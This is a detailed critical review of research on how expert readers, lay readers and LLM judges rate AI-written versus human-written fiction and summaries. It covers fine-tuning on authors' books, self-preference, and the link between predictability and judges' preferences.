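The experts chose the human excerpt about two and a half times as often as the AI one. Chakrabarty and colleagues overstate this preference when they describe the experts' ratios as six- to eight-fold. General readers didn't share the experts' strong preference. On fidelity, the confidence interval for general readers corresponds to choosing AI between 49% and 53% of the time, so any preference they had was very small.

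The averages also hide differences between the models. When judging quality, general readers preferred GPT-4o's prose to human prose 62% of the time, but experts did so only 19% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 50% and 19%. Experts preferred Claude's prose 43% of the time, with a confidence interval of 33% to 54%. That interval includes an even split, so experts clearly preferred human prose to GPT-4o's and Gemini's, but not to Claude's.

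### How far readers agreed with each other

The researchers measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 0 means readers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The experts' kappa was 0.58 for fidelity and 0.41 for quality. The general readers' kappa was 0.10 for fidelity and 0.08 for quality.

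When two options are about equally popular, two readers agree half the time by chance. A kappa of 0.08 then means that two general readers chose the same excerpt in about 54% of pairs. Two experts judging quality chose the same excerpt in about 77% of pairs, if the calculation counts each choice as a vote for the human or the AI.

The general readers' average of 57% is fairly precise because there were so many readers, but it is a poor guide to what any one of them would choose. Majority voting would exaggerate this slight preference for AI excerpts, as it does with the panels of three that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. If 19 readers each independently had a 57% chance of choosing the AI excerpt, the majority would choose it in about 74% of pairs.

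Chakrabarty and colleagues interpret low agreement as a sign that readers have different tastes, but it can also mean that readers didn't much care or didn't read closely. The researchers required a written reason for each choice, screened the reasons for AI writing, and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. But most people would need several minutes to read two 450-word excerpts, so someone who skimmed them could easily spend more than 30 seconds. Showing readers some of the same pairs again a week later would help distinguish these explanations, because people with a settled taste should mostly repeat their choices, even if they disagree with everyone else.

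The disagreement between the groups matters more for measuring stylistic bias. A judge that chose GPT-4o's prompted excerpts 62% of the time would match the general readers' rate exactly, but would favour the model 43 percentage points more than the experts did.

### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They divided the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. They then trained each copy to write the original passages from these descriptions, leaving out of the training data the passage that the human writers had imitated. Each fine-tuned model produced one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs.

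The table compares GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. The percentages show how often readers chose the model's text. The prompted results cover all 50 authors, but the fine-tuned results cover only 30.

| Readers | Question | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Odds ratio after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Fidelity | 32% | 74% | 8.16 |
| Experts | Quality | 19% | 58% | 1.87 |
| General readers | Fidelity | 53% | 80% | 16.65 |
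| General readers | Quality | 62% | 70% | 5.42 |

The experts' choices changed most. They went from rejecting GPT-4o's prose about four times out of five to choosing it slightly more often than the human writing.

It is less certain that the experts preferred the quality of the fine-tuned prose. Their choices split 58 to 42 overall, but they agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.67). They must therefore have agreed that the model won some pairs and lost others, which makes the overall figure depend heavily on which excerpts were tested. The paper's confidence interval, 52% to 64%, accounts for differences between readers but not between excerpts. Treating the 90 pairs as the sample gives a margin of about nine points either way, wide enough to include an even split. The true margin is probably wider still, because the 90 pairs contain only 30 different AI excerpts. The experts' 74%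 on fidelity is too far from an even split for a margin of this kind to include one.

If a fine-tuned model's excerpt left out part of the required content or copied a phrase from the original, the researchers generated another. They then had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, typos, awkward constructions and inconsistencies. The paper describes no such editing of the human excerpts. Readers were told to consider coherence and fluency when judging quality, so the corrections may have led some of them to choose the models' excerpts.

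General readers still favoured the fine-tuned models more than experts did. The evidence for this difference was strong for quality (p < 0.001) and weaker for fidelity (p = 0.021). The researchers had planned to recruit 120 general readers but ended up with 516, and in an earlier analysis with fewer readers, mentioned in their supplement, neither difference was significant. Adding participants after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely. This hardly matters for the quality result, which is strong, but it may matter for the fidelity result.

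### A limit of the models or a habit from training

Experts usually rejected GPT-4o's default prose, but after the model had some further training, they chose its prose at least about as often as human writing. Its default style was therefore not the best its architecture could produce. This fits the findings by Reinhart and colleagues and by Anand and colleagues that base models write more like people than finished assistants do.

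Prompting was not enough to change the style, even with 20 passages to imitate. One task was to retell a Junot Díaz story about a man whose fiancée discovers that he has cheated on her with 50 women. Prompted Gemini described a beach with "the sand stretching out like a metaphor for the distance between you". All three experts preferred the human imitation and criticized Gemini's for sentimentality, overwrought metaphors or a narrator who explains what to feel. In the fine-tuned GPT-4o's version, the man hears her crying in the bathroom. All three experts thought this version was closer to Díaz's style than the human imitation.

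The experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced the default style. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's polite manner to restrictions added after pretraining, but they didn't test a base model. Fine-tuning may have undone such restrictions or taught the model a great deal about one author. Training a copy of the model on Atwood's books and asking it to imitate Murakami would help separate these explanations. If the copy still avoided the usual AI habits, it would have learned more than Atwood's style.

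Chakrabarty and colleagues go further and say that readers' preferences reversed because fine-tuning removed recognisable AI quirks, such as clichés. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones (3%). Claude Opus 4.1 listed the clichés, and the researchers counted only those that two of them independently accepted. Excerpts in which clichés made up a larger share of the words tended to get higher Pangram scores (a correlation of 0.60). In the prompted excerpts, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3%, not significantly different from zero.

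These figures don't establish the cause. Even before fine-tuning, clichés explained less than a fifth of the link. Pangram gave nearly all the human excerpts a score close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI excerpts a score close to 1, so disliking high-scoring excerpts was almost the same as disliking AI excerpts. The experts could have been reacting to anything that distinguished the AI excerpts from the human ones. A direct test would be to replace the clichés in the prompted excerpts, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the experts' preferences changed.

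Fine-tuning is a cheap remedy for the default style. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, excluding the human work of turning the output into a book. The amount of training text, which ranged from 0.9 million to 10.9 million tokens, made no detectable difference. But each model learned to imitate one writer from that writer's books, so the study doesn't show how to fix the style of an assistant that has to answer everybody. It also doesn't establish whether the writers would permit this use of their work, which is the subject of the paper's legal argument.

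### What the writers said when they found out

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports different headline figures. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These results aren't independent evidence, because the two papers describe the same 50 authors, the same three models, the same number of writers with the same distinctions, and the same 150 and 90 pairs. The figures differ mainly because the 2026 paper counts the majority of three experts as a single verdict, which could easily turn a 73% expert preference for human writing into 83%. The 2026 paper's 131 lay judges may be an earlier part of the group of 516.

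Its main addition is a set of interviews with 21 of the writers. One of the researchers spoke with each for about an hour, a few weeks after the judging. By then, the writers had learned that a model wrote excerpts they had preferred. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some doubted their own expertise. Some began to see the value of writing in its process and intention instead of the quality of the finished text. They wanted publishers to disclose the use of AI, and creative-writing programmes to put more emphasis on exceptional and unusual styles.

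The interviews suggest that a writer's blind choice and considered judgment of the same text can differ, but they can't show which reflects the writer's real taste. Someone who has just preferred a machine's text to a fellow writer's has a reason to look for new criteria. Also, seven of the 28 writers didn't take part in the interviews.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also compared readers' written reasons for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said one excerpt was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. People don't always know why they prefer a text, but these explanations suggest that the two groups were looking for different things.

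### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier comparisons of AI and human fiction produced conflicting results. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that differences between readers largely explain the conflict. They reanalysed five collections with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. The table shows how often readers preferred AI texts in four of them.

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts by | Preferred AI |
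|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Film synopses from public databases | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| Creative-writing students | Five comic stories | 12 models | 23.0% |
| Literary experts | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Critics and writers | Stories from the New Yorker | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues calculated 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, readability, variety of themes and changes in emotional tone. They then trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two texts the reader would rate higher, based on how the texts differed in these features. For each model, they listed the features that helped most with the predictions, then sorted the lists into two groups by similarity. Most lay readers' lists fell into one group and most experts' lists into the other, while the creative-writing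 students' lists were more evenly divided.

The most useful features in the lay group included sentence length, complex syntax and readability. In the business students' collection, the AI synopses had longer and more complex sentences than the human ones but scored as easier to read on a measure based on long words. In the expert group, variety of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional tone were more useful. Pron's synopses varied more in sentence length than GPT-4's and were much less cheerful, with an average sentiment score of 0.05 compared with 0.78.

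Marco and colleagues' finding that the lay group valued a varied vocabulary looks unreliable. They define the vocabulary score as a number of words divided by a count of text segments, which can't be negative, but the average scores in the business students' collection were −646 for human texts and −239 for AI texts.

The groups of readers are also hard to compare because they saw different texts. The business students compared a model's writing with ordinary film synopses, while the critics compared models' writing with New Yorker stories. The critics might have preferred the model too if they had read the synopses. Weaker models also lowered the average in the second collection. GPT-4 scored highest there and beat the human stories on most criteria, even though readers preferred AI texts only 23% of the time.

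The features have the same problem. If the human stories in a collection are less cheerful than the AI ones, sentiment will help predict the choices of any reader who prefers the human stories, even one who doesn't care about cheerfulness. So the two groups may partly reflect differences between the collections rather than differences in taste. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and that establishing causes would require experiments that vary one feature at a time.

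In the imitation experiment, both groups judged the same pairs, so differences in the texts can't explain why GPT-4o scored 62% with general readers and 19% with experts. Expertise, or something that goes with it, matters. The earlier studies probably disagreed both because their readers differed in expertise and because the experts tended to compare AI fiction with stronger human writing.

### Short passages in a borrowed voice

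The imitation task is a good test of style because the summary fixes the events in advance, but it is a poor test of fiction as a whole. Neither the writers nor the models had to invent a plot, develop a character over several chapters or decide what was worth writing about. The human writers also had to suppress their own voices, so their excerpts may not have been their best work. The researchers didn't test whether readers preferred a model's excerpt to the author's own, because readers might have recognised the original. The results therefore don't show that a fine-tuned model writes as well as Atwood.

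The experts were also unusual in that they had studied in similar programmes, written the human excerpts and judged one another's work. They may have recognised and rewarded habits that these programmes teach, which would also raise their agreement. Established novelists, editors or devoted romance readers might choose differently.

Results varied greatly between authors. On fidelity, the fine-tuned model won 99% of the judgments for Roxane Gay but only 18% for Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction is full of profanity and internet slang. On quality, it won at least half of the judgments for 28 of the 30 authors. But each author's result rests on a single AI excerpt, and another excerpt from the same model might have done much better or worse. General readers also made 63 of the 72 judgments for each author.

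The three prompted models date from 2024, and later models write differently. The closest these papers come to a newer test is a New York Times quiz from March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as support. More than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones, close to the 57% among general readers in the experiment. However, people chose to take the quiz, and the overall figure doesn't separate experts from everyone else, so it can't show whether readers who rejected the older models' writing would prefer that of newer models.

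All these comparisons were also blind, whereas readers usually know, or think they know, who wrote a book. The business students rated AI synopses lower when these were labeled as AI-written. But they rated human synopses higher when these were falsely given the same label, so an AI label doesn't always lower ratings.

Readers who compare a single pair of excerpts also can't notice repetition across stories. Half of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected had a lighthouse in them, but someone who read only one would have no reason to object. A reader who prefers one AI excerpt to one human excerpt might therefore not enjoy reading many AI stories.

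## Model judges against human readers on stories and summaries

Chakrabarty and colleagues used only human judges to compare literary excerpts. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students and an LLM judge evaluated the same pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which has extra training in working through problems before it answers, and the other came from a model without that training. The LLM judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students chose it 55.2% of the time.

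### Sixty pairs of stories

The researchers took 20 premises from Reddit and Reedsy, a site for writers, including one in which the tree from the front yard knocks at the door during a storm and asks to come inside. For each premise, they made three pairs of stories, each story about 500 words long. One pair compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3. The other two compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. In one of these, GPT-5 adjusted its own reasoning length, and in the other, its reasoning effort was set to high. The DeepSeek comparison is the better test of the effect of reasoning because R1 and V3 share a base model, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably differ in many other ways.

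The students, undergraduates in English or psychology at one university, didn't know which model had written which story. For each pair, they chose which story had more of each of five qualities (authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity) and then which one they preferred overall. They couldn't declare a tie.

The judge instead rated each story separately from 1 to 5 on the same five qualities, and the story with the higher average counted as its choice. For each quality, the researchers used the combination of model and prompt that had best matched people's ratings of an older set of stories. The judge's scores correlated at 0.64 with those ratings. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the researchers had used the same ratings to choose the models and prompts. The older set also included much weaker stories, which are easier to tell from good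 ones.

| Comparison | People chose the reasoning model | 95% confidence interval | Judge chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4–77.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7–80.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% | 95% |

All three intervals include an even split, so the study doesn't show that readers preferred either model in any comparison. But the judge's rate is well above the top of every interval.

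Overall, the judge agreed with the majority of the students 64.9% of the time. A judge that always picked the reasoning model without reading the stories would do about as well. On the five qualities, 58.0% of the students' votes went to the reasoning model, and if seven readers each independently had a 58% chance of choosing it, the majority would choose it about 67% of the time. For overall preference in the DeepSeek pairs, the judge agreed with the majority in only six of the 20 pairs (30%). Since the judge chose R1 in 19 of the 20, the majority must have chosen R1 in only five or seven.

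Part of the gap could come from the judge being more consistent than people. It scored the reasoning models' stories 0.41 points higher on average, and when scores are converted into choices, even a small advantage wins every comparison if it is consistent. If the students had the same slight preference but applied it less consistently, they might choose GPT-5 60% of the time while the judge chose it every time. Greater consistency can't explain the DeepSeek result, where the students leaned the other way, although their preference wasn't statistically significant.

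### Shorter sentences explain only part of the gap

GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and the judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. The correlation between sentence length and score was −0.70 for engagement, −0.32 for authenticity and −0.09 for narrative complexity. Sentence length can therefore account for about half of the variation in engagement scores (the square of the correlation) and less than 1% of the variation in narrative complexity scores.

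The students also seemed to prefer shorter sentences. The shorter GPT-5's sentences were relative to GPT-4o's, the more students chose its story (a correlation of −0.55), so the judge's preference for shorter sentences may not be a bias. Neither correlation shows that sentence length itself mattered, because GPT-5's stories also differed from GPT-4o's in other ways.

Sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek verdicts, because R1's and V3's sentences differed by only 0.1 words on average. A general preference for longer stories doesn't explain them either. R1's story was longer in every pair, but within pairs across the whole study, the judge tended to give longer stories lower scores on most qualities. The researchers suggest that the judge may have responded to something they couldn't measure reliably, such as how openly a story states its emotions.

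In one DeepSeek pair, all seven students preferred V3's story to R1's. One wrote that R1's story "takes too long to reach the prompt". The judge preferred R1's story by 0.12 points. It also scored that story higher for engagement, although no student had chosen it on that criterion.

All five configurations favoured the reasoning models, choosing their stories in 87.4% to 98.8% of comparisons when ties are left out, or 77.7% to 96.3% when each tie counts as half a win. The five results aren't independent, since three configurations used Llama 3.1 70B with different prompts and a fourth used Llama 3.3 70B. But the fifth used Qwen3.5, which comes from another developer, and its preference was almost as strong as the strongest of the others (97.9% without ties).

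### A judge can match the majority and still lose the disagreement

The gap between 98.3% and 55.2% is a difference in averages. Even when a judge's average is right, its verdicts can fail to reflect disagreement between readers. Suppose seven readers split four to three over each of 100 pairs of stories, and a judge always picks the majority's choice. Its miscalibration rate is zero and its skew rate matches the majority's, so it has no bias by either measure, but its verdicts don't reflect 300 of the readers' 700 choices.

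Any two students preferred the same story in 51.9% of pairs on average, close to the 50% or so expected by chance. In one pair, the students split four to three, and one praised the imagery and dialogue of a story that another called "a step by step of the prompt given". All five configurations preferred GPT-5's story in that pair on every quality.

The researchers argue that the students had different standards and weren't just careless. For six of the seven, overall preference closely followed their choice on at least one of the five qualities. But a student who picked a favourite almost at random and then favoured it on every question would show the same pattern. The researchers also mention that all seven agreed on three pairs, which suggests they could recognise a clear difference. This is weak evidence, because seven people choosing by coin toss would all agree on about one pair in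 60, and on three or more pairs about 7% of the time.

The differences between individual students are more convincing. One chose the reasoning model in 48 of the 60 pairs, far more often than chance would explain, and another in only 22. Some carelessness is still possible, since one student took a median of 108 seconds to read two stories and answer six questions. The researchers kept that student's answers because they came from a professional reader, and removing the answers barely changed the results.

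Training a reward model on the judge's verdicts would exaggerate the difference between the stories, whether the students had strong tastes or hardly cared. Under the Bradley–Terry model, winning 55.2% of the students' choices corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.21, and winning 98.3% of the judge's corresponds to 4.08. A reward model trained on the judge's choices would therefore give the reasoning models' stories nearly 20 times the advantage that one trained on the students' choices would.

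### Human stories against AI stories

Both stories in each of those pairs came from a model. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit with 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models. A total of 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. Llama 3.3 70B rated all the stories on the same qualities, with a separate prompt for each quality. The table gives average scores for five of the 11 qualities.

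| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge, Llama, scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, while people scored them significantly higher on only two, authenticity and elaboration. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, although Llama hadn't written any of the stories.

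Counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement between the judge and people. The judge rated the AI stories 0.10 points higher for creativity and people rated them 0.11 points higher, but only the judge's difference was significant, because its scores hardly varied. For elaboration, people favoured the AI stories by more than the judge did. The judge's preference was much stronger on other qualities, such as novelty, where it rated the AI stories 0.70 points higher and people rated them 0.15 points higher. Its preference might have looked larger still if the scale had gone above 5.

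The judge gave all 100 AI stories a perfect score on six qualities, including originality and creativity, so its scores can't be used to find the most original story or the most creative of the five models.

The human baseline also has a weakness. Participants could read the stories in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read them in Italian read a model's wording, which may have made the human and AI stories seem more alike.

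The judge was also poor at ranking the human stories among themselves. Its rankings correlated with people's at 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. But each story had only about two human ratings, so the human ranking is unreliable, and even an excellent judge might not match it closely.

### Preferences that don't depend on correctness

If readers hardly agree with each other, a judge has no clear human preference to match. WritingPreferenceBench, a test from Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reduces this problem by keeping only pairs of texts on which most annotators agreed. It contains 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, from poems and stories to speeches and product reviews. It also tries to prevent a model from finding the preferred text just by spotting mistakes:

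1. Twenty models each wrote five responses to every prompt. One prompt asked for a poem about the broken refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen.
2. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses, for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.
3. Trained annotators scored the remaining responses from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and good enough to publish).
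4. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths weren't too far apart.

A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it chooses the text that the annotators preferred. The 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9% and the seven reward models 58.2%. Four of the reward models were the usual kind, which gives a score without an explanation, and these averaged 52.7%. The best reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, writes out its reasoning before choosing a text, and it reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

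Ying and colleagues suggest that judging creative writing may require this kind of explicit reasoning. Their results make that doubtful, because two other reward models that reason in the same way scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Reasoning didn't reliably help the LLM judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, well below the 68.7% scored by Doubao 1.5 Pro, which has no special reasoning training.

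Some of the judges weren't guessing, although the average of 53.9% is close to what guessing would produce. In Chinese, o3 chose the text the annotators liked less in 58% of 600 pairs, which would very rarely happen by chance. In English scriptwriting, 13 of the 14 judges chose the less popular script more than half the time. The percentages imply that there were only 23 pairs of scripts, but a result this consistent suggests that the judges shared a taste the annotators didn't have.

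The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. The medians were closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long texts account for much of the difference. Some of the 81.8% could still reflect a preference for longer texts. Two of the ordinary reward models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error and makes the reward models' averages uncertain.

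### Summaries, where people and judges agree

Model judges don't always favour what models write. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese novels, scientific papers, news reports, recorded talks and European Union laws. People and the five models rated each summary on informativeness, faithfulness to the source, coherence and conciseness, then ranked the summaries overall. The researchers left out each model's ratings of its own work.

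People preferred the human-written summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of source, and the LLM judges preferred them in 70% to 95%. Both groups rated the human-written summaries as more informative and faithful. People found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent than the human-written ones, while the LLM judges gave the human-written ones little or no advantage on coherence.

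The difference from the fiction studies must depend on the task as well as on the use of newer judges. The fiction studies relied mainly on older Llama models, but Qwen3.5 was a judge in both the summarisation study and the study of psychological depth. It nearly always preferred the reasoning models' stories, yet it rated human summaries above those of other models for content.

One difference is that a judge can check a summary against its source. It can see whether a summary of a law leaves out an exception or invents a deadline, but it has no document to consult when it decides whether a story is moving. The summarisation results give this explanation some support. The judges' scores put two summaries in the same order as people's scores 79% to 84% of the time for informativeness, but only 72% to 78% of the time for coherence. The same people and judges scored the same texts, so differences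 between studies can't explain this gap. It is modest, though, and coherence depends less on personal taste than a story's emotional effect does.

The choice of readers probably contributed too. Liu and colleagues tested 787 applicants and kept the 167 whose scores closely matched those of experts on all four qualities. They reminded annotators of the standards whenever agreement fell too low, and excluded anyone whose scores drifted too far from everyone else's. This procedure makes sense for finding omissions in a summary of a law, but in a study of fiction it would remove the readers with unusual tastes and make a judge with a single taste look more accurate.

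How much the texts differ in quality may also matter. The human summaries were clearly better in content, and both people and model judges noticed. The stories by reasoning and non-reasoning models were much closer in quality, at least to the students, so a small stylistic preference could decide the judge's verdict. This would fit the earlier tests with rewritten answers, in which flattery swayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly when neither answer was clearly better.

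Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same summaries to readers who have no special training or access to the sources, and asking only which they would rather read. Liu and colleagues point out that when some earlier studies asked for a single overall preference, people liked models' summaries at least as much as human ones. If untrained readers chose the models' more fluent summaries, the agreement between people and judges would depend on readers having learned to check the content first.

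## Whether judges prefer text they find predictable

Llama 3.3 70B scored AI stories above human ones even though it hadn't written any of them. It may have scored them higher because it could predict their text more easily. If training teaches a model to prefer predictable text, the same training might also make the model's own writing more predictable.

Researchers measure predictability with perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually followed the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

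$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the two tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.693 and 2.079, and their average is 1.386, so the text's perplexity is $e^{1.386}$, or 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable for that model, but the same text might have a high perplexity under another model.

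### From self-preference to predictability

The hypothesis grew out of research on self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to favour text that it, or a similar model, wrote. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suggested that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. They fine-tuned models in ways that changed how well the models could recognise their own summaries, and found that self-preference increased with self-recognition.

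Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, pointed out that this work didn't compare the judges with people. They used an early collection of 33,000 Arena conversations, in which users had already voted, and had eight of the competing models judge the answers. They measured bias as the rate at which a judge agrees with people who preferred the judge's own answer, minus the rate at which it agrees with people who preferred the other answer. GPT-4 had the highest bias, 0.52, agreeing 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second. Three models had slightly negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

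The measure can make a good judge look biased. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 95% of pairs, and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time. GPT-4 would then win 86% of the votes, close to the 88% it actually won. A judge that always chose the better answer would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, and would get a bias score of 0.67.

Later researchers have tried to separate bias from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) warns that a strong model may give its own answers high scores because they are good, and reports less self-preference in larger models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) considers whether judges favour their own wrong answers because they are unable to identify the right ones. To test this, the paper replaces a judge's wrong answer with another model's and checks whether the preference remains. It finds that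 uncertainty accounts for some of what earlier work reported as self-preference.

Wataoka and colleagues offered a different explanation for why judges seem to favour their own writing. A model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict, so a judge that favours predictable text will seem to favour itself. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity under the judge, which is lower for more predictable text, and compared the judge's choices with people's. Four of the six models they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. In those four, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.

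The researchers conclude that self-preference is essentially a preference for predictable text, but they couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, fits this explanation poorly because it favoured predictable answers but slightly undervalued its own. Grouping answers by perplexity also doesn't control for their length or clarity, so a judge that favoured clear writing could produce the same pattern.

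### How a taste for familiar text would change a writer

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people also prefer familiar, predictable text to equally good but less usual text, and that training passes this preference on to models. They call it typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more if they had seen them before, and judged text more truthful if it was easy to read.

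Their theory adds a bonus for familiarity to the reward. If the starting model gives an answer the probability $p$, the answer receives $\alpha \ln p$ on top of whatever it earns for quality, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bias. For two equally good answers A and B, the quality scores cancel, leaving

$$r_A - r_B = \alpha \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

In theory, RLHF with a drift penalty of weight β multiplies the starting odds by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. Substituting the bonus gives

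$$\text{new odds} = \frac{p_A}{p_B} \times \left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{\alpha/\beta} = \left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

Training therefore raises the odds to a power above 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive. Suppose a model uses one of two equally good phrasings 80% of the time and the other 20%, for odds of 4 to 1. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2 and the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94% and 6%. A larger $\alpha$ or a weaker penalty would make the second phrasing even rarer. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

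In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and measured how predictable each answer was to a base model. They found that $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other answer in its pair had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

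These estimates need converting before they go into the formula for the power, because the researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 for the whole answer. With β = 0.1, the power would be about 1.06, which would turn a split of 80 to 20 into 81 to 19. A much weaker penalty or repeated training could still produce a large effect.

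Two answers rated equally correct may also differ in clarity or organisation, and a clear answer may be easier to predict. In a further test, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four collections. But GPT-4 had chosen the preferred answers in one of these collections, so the result for that collection isn't evidence about human taste.

The theory explains why common phrasings become more common, but not why rare ones do. Raising the odds to a power above 1 makes a rare word rarer if the alternatives are equally good, but "underscore" became 29 times as common in Llama's abstracts. Training also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models are sometimes more varied than the text they should match, depending on the model and dataset.

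### Following two models through training

If raters' taste for familiar text shaped both how models write and how they judge, the two should change together during training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The developers of both published the model from each stage of training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the model after DPO. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

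Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made". The researchers discarded 11 empty answers, which left 1,389 stories. They measured how predictable each story was using the base model of the other family, so that no model scored its own writing.

At first, they gave the reading model only the story. The opening words of any text are hard to predict without context, so very short stories looked very original. A one-word answer, "Silence", got a score equivalent to a perplexity of about 490. They corrected this by placing the prompt before the story and scoring only the story's tokens.

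Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. Because base models can't reliably follow instructions, the researchers showed the judge both stories, followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

A regression then estimated how the judge's choice depended on the difference in predictability, with length held equal. Its slope is the change in the probability of choosing a story when that story's average surprise, the logarithm of its perplexity, rises by one. A negative slope means the judge favours predictable stories. For example, the stories that OLMo-2's judges read differed in average surprise by a mean of 0.40, so a slope of −0.057 raises the probability of choosing the more predictable one by about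 2.3 percentage points.

The table sets the two results side by side. The perplexities are conversions of the paper's average surprise scores.

| Model | Perplexity of its stories | Slope as a judge | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 6.8 | −0.057 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 5.7 | −0.048 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 5.9 | −0.064 | −0.16 to 0.03 |
| OLMo-2 final | 5.9 | −0.069 | −0.18 to 0.03 |
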